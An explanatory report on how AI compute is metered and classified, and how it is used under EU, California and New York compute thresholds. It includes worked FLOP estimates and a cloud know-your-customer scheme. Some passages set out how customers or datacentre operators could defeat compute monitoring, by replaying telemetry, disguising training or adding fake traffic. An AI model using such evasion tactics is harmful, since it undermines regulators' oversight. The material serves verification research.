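# Measuring, classifying and labelling AI compute at cloud and datacentre boundaries

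## AI compute and the boundaries where it can be measured

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Much of it is in very large datacentres, and governments have begun to impose legal duties that depend on how much of it a company uses and for what. To apply these rules, somebody has to find out how many chips are in use, who is using them, and whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Most methods measure this at a boundary: the edge of a customer's account, a chip, an electricity supply or a datacentre's network.

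The basic component of AI compute is the AI accelerator, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines as a chip built to speed up data processing for AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). An accelerator contains many small cores that do the same simple arithmetic on whole arrays of numbers at once. This suits neural networks, whose work is almost entirely multiplying large tables of numbers together. A single multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), and people measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations.

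*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "node" for a single computer with its own processors, memory and storage, often with several accelerators, and "cluster" for a group of linked nodes that can share one task. A datacentre houses clusters and keeps them powered and cool. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Four times in five, such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site's size is a poor guide to how it is used, because one site can run many workloads at once or serve several companies. A workload here means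 a computing task on given hardware, such as one training run or one model-serving job.

### Training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights, and training means finding good values for them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how the error in those predictions would change if each weight changed slightly. The result, one number per weight, is the gradient. In the optimizer update, the chip adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error before starting the next batch.

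A large run spreads this over thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement each chip holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, so each ends up with a different gradient. Before anyone can update the weights, the chips have to pool their results. With N chips, gradients g₁ to g_N, weights w and a small step size η, the plainest version of the rule is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N, and then w_new = w − η·g.

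The averaging requires every chip to send data to others and wait for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power draw is therefore high while the chips compute heavily and lower while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second.

Inference is the use of a trained model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. It needs only forward passes. The model processes the prompt and then produces its answer piece by piece, with another forward pass for each piece, and its weights do not change. Large models may still be spread over several chips that exchange data, but not gradients. A serving system adds and drops users' requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues expect its power draw to fluctuate irregularly.

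Training also takes more computation than running a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice the operations of a forward pass. A training step therefore takes roughly three times as many operations as running the same data through the model once, and a company that wants to disguise training cannot avoid using the extra energy. The two activities mix in practice. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, is training on a modest scale. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two, because the model first generates answers and the software then updates the weights according to how well those answers scored.

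### Metering, classification, marking and policing

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 AI chips from a compute provider, a company that offers access to such chips, usually as a cloud service. The customer declares that the chips will serve a chatbot. At eight chips per machine, a common layout, that is 125 machines. The provider, or a regulator overseeing it, might want to do four things.

Metering is the measurement of how much compute is available or has gone into a job. The simplest method multiplies the peak speed of the chips a customer has rented by the rental time. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak of an Nvidia H100, then 1,000 of them could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ in a 30-day month. Real workloads never reach the peak. At 34% utilisation, which Heim and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, the month's total is about 9 × 10²³, and the customer would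 need a little over eleven months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model is highly capable. Readings from the hardware give better estimates than an assumed utilisation. With either method, the total is only an upper bound for any one workload, because the compute could have gone into a single training run, a dozen small ones, or running a chatbot.

Classification means deciding which kind of workload a customer ran. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep its chips almost constantly busy, show regular traffic patterns between nodes and exchange little data with the internet. A popular chatbot should receive requests and send answers over the network all day, with a load that rises and falls with user demand. These are tendencies, so a classifier returns a probability, and whoever acts on it has to accept some false alarms, which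 are flags on work that the customer declared correctly and was allowed to do.

Marking links a workload to a class, a customer or a licence in a record that others can check. In the example, the provider might enter "inference, customer 4417" in its database as soon as it receives the customer's declaration, or only after comparing the declaration with its own readings. The entry is much more reliable if the provider has made that comparison.

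When use breaks a limit or contradicts its label, a provider can enforce the rules by refusing access, slowing or stopping the job, or reporting it. Heim and colleagues rightly want enforcement kept separate from verification. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of something the police know and its own measurements don't show, while a mismatch in the measurements may warrant only a phone call.

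Marking is different because a workload carries no label of its own. An accelerator receives instructions to multiply tables of numbers, and the forward pass of a training step uses the same multiplications as the forward pass of a chatbot. The customer can name its job "chatbot-prod", but the chips would compute the same thing under any other name. An internet packet, by contrast, has a header field for its class. For compute, every mark is a record kept somewhere else, such as a row in the provider's database, a log file, an entry in a regulator's registry, or a hash (a short fingerprint of data) on a verifier's disk. The mark can therefore be wrong from the start, and it can also go out of date. If the customer serves a chatbot on Monday and starts a training run on the same 1,000 chips on Tuesday, Monday's entry stays unchanged until somebody measures again.

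### Four places to measure

Where that measurement happens decides what it can show and who is in a position to falsify it.

| Boundary | What a reading there gives | Who controls it when a provider checks a customer | Who controls it when an outside verifier checks the datacentre's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Identity, number and type of chips, hours of use | Provider | Operator, who keeps the books |
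| Chip | Utilisation, memory use, power, temperature | Provider, unless the customer runs all the software on the machine | Operator, unless the hardware protects the readings |
| Power feed | Electricity drawn over time | Provider | Verifier, if it owns and seals the meter |
| Network gateway | Data entering and leaving | Provider | Operator runs the link; a device that both sides can check sits on it |

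AI compute is easiest to measure at the customer account, because providers already keep usage records for billing. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake much of their identity information but can hardly alter the hours and hardware they pay for. These records do not show what the customer is computing.

Counters built into the chip supply routine readings, or telemetry, without touching the customer's code or data. Who controls these counters varies, even within the cloud. The provider usually runs a layer of software beneath the customer's own, but some customers rent "bare metal", a machine on which they are responsible for all the software. The provider can then still measure reliably at the network, which it continues to control.

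Electricity can be measured at several points in a datacentre. Gargiulo and Kulp clamp a probe around the supply cables of a single GPU, while Kimpson and colleagues consider a meter at the rack or at the input to the whole facility. Measuring closer to the chip gives more information about a single job but requires more access. The 1,000 chips in the example, with their servers, draw perhaps one or two megawatts. That would be too little to distinguish in the total on the main feed of a site like New Carlisle, but a meter on their own racks would easily detect it.

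The network gateway carries traffic between the datacentre and the outside world, which engineers call north-south traffic, as opposed to the east-west traffic between machines inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that crosses the gateway. This would make it hard to get the results of a secret workload out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the workload from running. It works only if there is no other way out, so the proposal assumes that somebody physically monitors the site for extra cables and transmitters. Similarly, a power meter is of little use if the site has a second, unmetered feed.

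### A provider checking a customer, a verifier checking an operator

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of evader, and the distinction matters more than the choice of instrument.

A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or hardware. If it has declared that it is running a chatbot but is training a model instead, it can try to disguise the training by slowing it down, interleaving it with real inference, or splitting it among several providers. It cannot alter the provider's bills or, usually, the readings from the chips. The provider can therefore trust its own measurements, but it still has to work out what kind of workload produced them.

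The other is the operator, the party that runs the datacentre and controls its hardware and software. Suppose the 1,000 chips belong to an AI company with its own facility, and the company tells a regulator that they serve a chatbot. The regulator, or a treaty inspector in the same position, is the verifier, and has reason to doubt every reading that comes through the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could report telemetry it never measured, or replay a recording of permitted work while running something else. A better classifier does not solve this problem, because the data it receives may be false. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method works against an operator only if some protection in the hardware keeps the operator from switching off the counters, changing their values or feeding invented ones to the monitor. The alternative is an instrument that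 the operator does not control, such as a sealed power meter.

Many of the most important AI companies are harder to check because they run their own datacentres. Heim and colleagues observed that the provider and customer are then "essentially the same entity" and have a motive to collude, and suggested whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases. Not all developers own the datacentres they use. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, which held the size record in late 2024, as owned by SpaceXAI and used by its competitor Anthropic. But even an independent provider earns its money from the customer it is supposed to check, so a regulator that relies on its reports may want some way to check the provider too.

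### Who wants these measurements

Regulators are drawn to compute because it is easier to control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. However, the same chips serve both harmless and worrying purposes. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more dual-use than fissile material. This is why counting chips is not enough and so much effort goes into classification.

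The most ambitious use of compute measurement would be to verify an international limit on AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot check that rivals do the same. Employees of the leading AI companies made a similar case in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan's *Fortune* article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. A week later the US congressman Gottheimer put their number above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately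 pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the experts Nolan interviewed, a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a slowdown that a neutral party can verify. The request is for tools in general, so reading it as an endorsement of power meters or gateway devices would be a stretch.

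Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they survey do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined opponent, and that a badly designed scheme could leak trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether the limit was set at a sensible level. Instruments at known datacentres cannot find unknown ones, and Baker and colleagues treat that search as a separate task.

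Export controls create a more immediate demand. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips according to their performance, but Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to check who uses a chip after the sale, or for what, or to stop a restricted buyer from renting the same capacity through the cloud. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how exported chips were used, the US government might be able to replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules and let American firms sell more.

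Reporting duties require the least technology, since a developer can add up its own operations and report the total. When Ansari compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026, none had an independent technical means of checking that such figures were accurate, or that developers had disclosed every training run they should have.

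## Counting training operations under European and US state law

Under laws that depend on compute, developers count the operations themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, the figure used earlier in President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

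| Law | Threshold (operations) | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be one of the most advanced, and so a "systemic risk", unless its developer can persuade the Commission otherwise. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU AI Act calls the developer the model's "provider", which is not the same as a compute provider. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's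 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission considers this reasonable because developers allocate chips before starting such a run. Once the developer knows that the run will exceed the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep a running count while it continues to develop the model. The AI Office can request documents and run its own tests on the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for failure to notify. Developers have until August 2027 to bring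 models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Developers in California have to disclose less. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer carries out later. The act contains no formula or error margin, and developers decide for themselves whether they exceed the threshold, without having to tell the state their total. A developer that exceeds it must publish a report with each new model above the threshold and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The act's whistleblower protection is probably the closest thing to a check on the total, because it covers staff who work on safety risks and might know that the figure was wrong.

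US states are slowly introducing outside checks on AI developers. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, published by Mondaq, describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. They set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary tier of state-approved ones, but no developer has to hire either kind. In November Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, though this is not law (*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, Random Lengths News, 2026). New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who from January will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups Illinois's law with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency,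 safety frameworks and incident reporting. From 2028 the Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

### Two formulas

The Commission describes two methods but lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%.

The hardware method is the one that gave the monthly total for the 1,000 rented chips:

C = N × L × H × U

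N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the operations for each period separately and adds the results.

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model needs. For large language models of the plainest kind, the Commission gives the approximation

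C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the structure of a training step. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes four more.

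The architecture formula applies to "dense" models, in which every weight helps to process every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a developer who multiplied by all of them would overstate the total. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. According to the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites, this computation is small as long as the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) is well above a twelfth of the passage length. The Commission's footnote instead compares the passage length with the total number of parameters. This looks like a mistake, because practically any language model would pass that test.

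Developers using the hardware method most often go wrong with H, the chip's peak speed. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and an H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers is twice its peak for 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas the US export-control measure of a chip multiplies speed by bit length. A developer therefore has to use the peak for the precision it trained in, or its estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

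The Commission tried both methods on eight small models to set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. It normally treats a model above this threshold as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, images or video, a classification that brings lighter duties such as documentation. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million weights but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ operations, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

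### The same run counted both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, for anyone to apply both formulas. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. By architecture, that gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. The chip's peak at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations a second, and Meta reported utilisation of between 38% and 43%. At the lower figure the total is

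(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

and at the higher one it is 4.7 × 10²⁵. The hardware method therefore comes out 10% to 25% above the architecture method.

Some of the difference is arithmetic that the short formula omits. Llama's width is 16,384 and Meta trained it mostly on passages of 8,192 tokens, so the omitted arithmetic adds about 8,192 / (12 × 16,384), or 4%, and more late in training, when Meta lengthened the passages. Idle time probably explains more of the difference. Meta measured utilisation while the job was running, but the chip-hours presumably include time when the chips sat idle after a failure. Meta reported that the job was making progress more than 90% of the time, so almost a tenth of the hours could have produced nothing. Together, the two effects would cover most of the gap. The hours may also include some later fine-tuning, but Meta did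 not publish a breakdown.

The gap makes no legal difference, because all the figures are well above the European threshold and well below the American one. If Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, a 30% margin would extend to 4.9 × 10²⁵ and cover both hardware figures. The margin matters more for a run that a developer estimates at 9 × 10²⁴. The true figure could be nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold, and the developer could in good faith not report the run.

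### What belongs in the total

The question of which work a developer has to include causes more disagreement than the formulas do. For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it requires the cumulative total, which in principle covers everything that improved the model's capabilities before release.

Developers often have a model write synthetic training data for another model or for its own next version. Unless that data is publicly accessible, the operations used to generate it count towards the training total, including those used for examples the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the best 10.

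Developers need not count safety tests, or failed experiments that taught their engineers something but did not otherwise contribute to the model. They also do not count recomputation, a common technique in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them during the backward pass. The chips do perform those operations, so a perfect operation counter built into every chip would give a higher number than the one the Commission asks for.

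The most generous exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total, although any compute the large model uses to generate private training data for the small one does. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, never releases it, and then uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a distilled version that it sells. The distilled model could stay under the European threshold even though much of its ability came from a training run that used ten times the threshold.

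How fine-tuning compute is counted depends on who does the fine-tuning. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.4 trillion tokens on a model of Llama's size. The Commission says that few modifications are currently this large and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

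### Where training shades into inference

These rules assume that a developer can tell which of its operations were training. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because most of the work can be inference. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers to maths and coding problems, and its developer trains it on the best tenth. Writing the answers needs only forward passes, at two operations per weight per token:

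2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training on the one trillion tokens that the developer kept takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations, so more than three quarters of the total operations are inference. Under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, all of them should count. A developer that applied the 6PD formula only to the tokens it trained on would report less than a quarter of the true figure. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, but its definition leaves unclear whether the discarded attempts count. The hardware method also needs adjusting, because chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

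A forward pass can change class after it has run. When a chatbot answers a customer's question on Monday, that is inference. If the developer adds the answer to a private training set on Friday, then on a literal reading of the synthetic-data rule, Monday's operations become part of the next model's training compute, even though no measurement taken on Monday could have shown that they would.

Training totals also exclude the computation a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. For a model with 100 billion weights, a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶. A company can thus get better results from the same model by using a hundred times as much computation per question, without increasing the training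 total that determines its legal duties.

### Whether the total tracks capability

Legislators chose training operations as a proxy for what a model can do, but a disclosure from Anthropic gives reason to doubt the US state threshold of 10²⁶ operations in particular. In December 2026, the company's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

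On those numbers, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic itself probably still falls under SB 53, because some of its models may exceed the law's threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the company's top models, Mythos and Fable, do. But the duty to publish a report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold, so SB 53 would not require the safety reports that Anthropic also publishes on its smaller models.

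Kaplan's statement also weakens a common objection to lower thresholds. In late November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed federal cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported the comparison behind his argument, that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff. The cutoff may raise costs for small companies, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models take less than ten times the cutoff.

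Part of the reason is that developers now get large gains after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict, and by Anthropic's internal index of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the test set-ups varied, so small differences mean little, but o3's 12-point lead despite its worse loss is harder to dismiss.

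This evidence counts most heavily against a limit on pretraining alone. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed broader common limits in November, based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan worries that developers facing a limit only on pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. The European and Californian totals include reinforcement learning, so they avoid the crudest form of this problem. They still count operations in every stage equally, although the stages may add very different amounts of capability. Totals also do not always rise from one generation to the next. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

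A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. Ansari notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. But better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Nesov guessed that the methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations before them would take 10²⁶ now. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

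The larger worry for backslashN is international agreements that depend on monitoring big clusters, because developers outside the monitored sites may soon have enough compute to matter. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. At the speed and utilisation of the earlier example, 10,000 H100s would take a little over eleven months to perform 10²⁶ operations. An installation of that size is still conspicuous, though far smaller than the largest sites.

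### A cheap first filter

A threshold based on training operations can be defended even if operations are a poor measure of danger. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose a numerical threshold because it thought it impossible to list every capability that matters, and because the many companies that have to work out whether the law applies to them need a simple test. The number of operations combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, and a small developer can see within minutes that it is far below the threshold.

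A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when a regulator still has time to prepare. Kaplan would rather combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. These are closer to what legislators care about, but the first two need a model to test. It makes sense to use the compute estimate to decide which companies must do the more expensive tests.

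How well the compute filter works depends on what happens to the models it sorts wrongly. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission has said it will not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption, because a model with good safeguards still has the capabilities that made it risky. SB 53 has no procedure for exempting a model above its threshold or designating one below it. From 2027 a state department will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Until the legislature acts, a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition of a frontier model, however capable it is.

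## Cloud providers as record keepers and checkers of customer workloads

Compute providers record how many chips they rent to a developer, and for how long, so that they can bill for them. These records are a valuable second source of figures because today's legal thresholds rely entirely on what developers report about themselves, as the 2026 forum post *FLOP Around and Find Out* points out. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use providers' records to check developers, much as they already use banks to catch money launderers. Banks verify their customers' identities, keep records of payments and report suspicious ones. The scheme should be easier to supervise than banking, because far fewer companies can supply the chips for a frontier training run than offer bank accounts.

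### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

Securing means protecting models and data from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, keep customers' systems apart and run firewalls, while customers handle security for their own programs and staff. Heim and colleagues judge this adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers.

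As a record keeper, a provider only has to store information about who used which hardware. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use these records to trace who had trained it. The provider would usually hand over its records only when a regulator had legal grounds to ask, although a law could also require it to report very large training runs without being asked.

Verifying takes more work, because the provider has to compare its records with what the customer says. Suppose a customer says it trained several small models, none above a legal threshold. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim or looks more like one large run.

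Enforcement is technically simple when the target is an account, because providers can close one at any time and often do. They could also withhold chips until a customer shows that it has notified the government of a planned run, or pause a job that has used up its approved compute. They cannot yet block a particular model wherever it runs, because they would have to look at customers' code or data to recognise it. In 2024, Heim and colleagues also found no explicit US legal authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run because somebody might later misuse the model. They wanted legislation to create such powers, with a right of appeal.

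The main advantage of controlling cloud access rather than chip sales is that providers can cut customers off. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that a government cannot recall a chip once a company has exported it. A cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can end the service the same day.

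### What providers already know

Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already had most of the information they would need.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
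| Billing data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster readings | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine readings | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Training program, dataset, settings | No | Does not arise, because the provider cannot normally see them |

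The records that are hardest to fake are the least informative about the workload. Readings from clusters and machines are more informative, and providers already collect them to find faults and improve their service. Using them for regulation still carries some risk to confidentiality, because detailed readings can reveal something about the customer's data.

A regulator might want to know more, such as which dataset a developer used or whether it really ran a safety test. For these checks, Heim and colleagues prefer confidential computing and reject letting providers read their customers' code. In confidential computing, a protected area of the chip runs the program and issues a signed statement about it without revealing the rest. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated this use of it in commercial service.

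### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to count a customer's operations, which they call compute accounting.

The provider calculates the theoretical budget from the customer's bill, using the same multiplication as the European Commission's hardware method. It knows the number of chips and the time from its own records, but has to assume the utilisation.

The empirical budget replaces that assumption with measurements. Counters inside a chip record how many instructions it has executed, and a provider can also measure the flow of data to and from the chip's memory or between machines. If the provider can't access these readings, it can measure power draw instead, though power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

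At full speed, the earlier customer's 1,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the counters show that the chips averaged 25% of their peak, the actual total was about 6.5 × 10²³. This is an upper bound for any one workload, since the customer may have run several. Even a single run's legal total could be lower, because the counters include the recomputation that the Commission leaves out.

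The theoretical budget is a safe upper bound only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation. Heim and colleagues assume 34%, which would have understated the compute used in Meta's Llama 3.1 run by between 11% and 21%, because the chips in that run reached 38% to 43%. A provider can tighten either bound with a map of its network, because unconnected machines cannot have worked on the same parallel run.

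Heim and colleagues use the theoretical method to show how few customers would matter. They say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. This figure appears to be too high. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, and the H100's peak at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations a second, so one chip performs

(989 × 10¹²) × 0.34 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations.

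The number of chips needed is then

10²⁶ / (2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000.

With 60,000 chips, the customer would reach 10²⁶ operations in 57 days and about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in the full 90 days. The paper does not include the calculation behind its figure, which would be correct if the chips ran at about 22% of their peak.

The general point still holds, because few customers rent 38,000 chips either. But a provider that looked more closely only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss one with 40,000, who could pass the threshold in 86 days. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take less than six months. Because time matters as much as the number of chips, Heim and colleagues want providers to record both the total compute a customer has used and the rate at which the customer is using it.

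### From a declaration to a check

A provider that knows how much compute a customer used still has to find out what the customer used it for. Heim and colleagues sketch a process that combines the customer's declaration with automatic classification. For example, a customer might ask for 40,000 H100s and declare that it will use them to serve a chatbot.

1. Before any customer arrives, the provider lists the hardware configurations on which someone could train a frontier model within a reasonable time and budget. The list may be short, since providers tend to specialise in a few types of machine. A cluster of 40,000 H100s with fast links would be on it.
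2. The provider records readings from known workloads on each configuration, labelling each recording as training, inference or something else. It can simulate workloads that it has not run, and pool its recordings with those of other providers.
3. From these recordings it sets thresholds that separate the categories, or trains a classifier to do so, and tests the result on the collected data.
4. When the customer applies, the provider verifies its identity. For a customer this large, the check could extend to the people who ultimately own or control the company.
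5. The customer declares what it intends to do with the hardware, and may also have to declare each sufficiently large workload.
6. While the chips are running, the provider compares the declaration with the automatic classification. Steady, near-constant use with little internet traffic would not fit a chatbot.
7. If the classifier is unsure or disagrees with the declaration, the provider investigates. It might ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does with an odd payment, before it reports anything to a regulator.

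When a customer declares what a workload is, the provider only needs to check whether its readings are consistent with that declaration, which is easier than classifying the workload from the readings alone. If the customer lied, the regulator also has a false statement to act on.

The weak point is probably the collection of labelled recordings. Few customers run workloads on tens of thousands of chips, so a provider may have little to learn from except simulations. Algorithms and hardware also change, so last year's recordings may not resemble this year's training runs. Heim and colleagues cite research classifiers that reached 95% accuracy, but warn that the researchers mostly ran standardised workloads themselves. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

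A determined customer could also disguise its work, for example by using a less efficient algorithm or adding fake traffic. Heim and colleagues think the expense would discourage many customers. A run on 38,000 chips for 90 days takes about 82 million chip-hours, so a disguise that made it take 20% longer would add about 16 million. A developer might accept that expense to avoid a ban, but would have little reason to do so just to avoid a reporting duty.

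### The American trial

The United States came closest to putting part of this into law, through two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving on before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this effort to AI.

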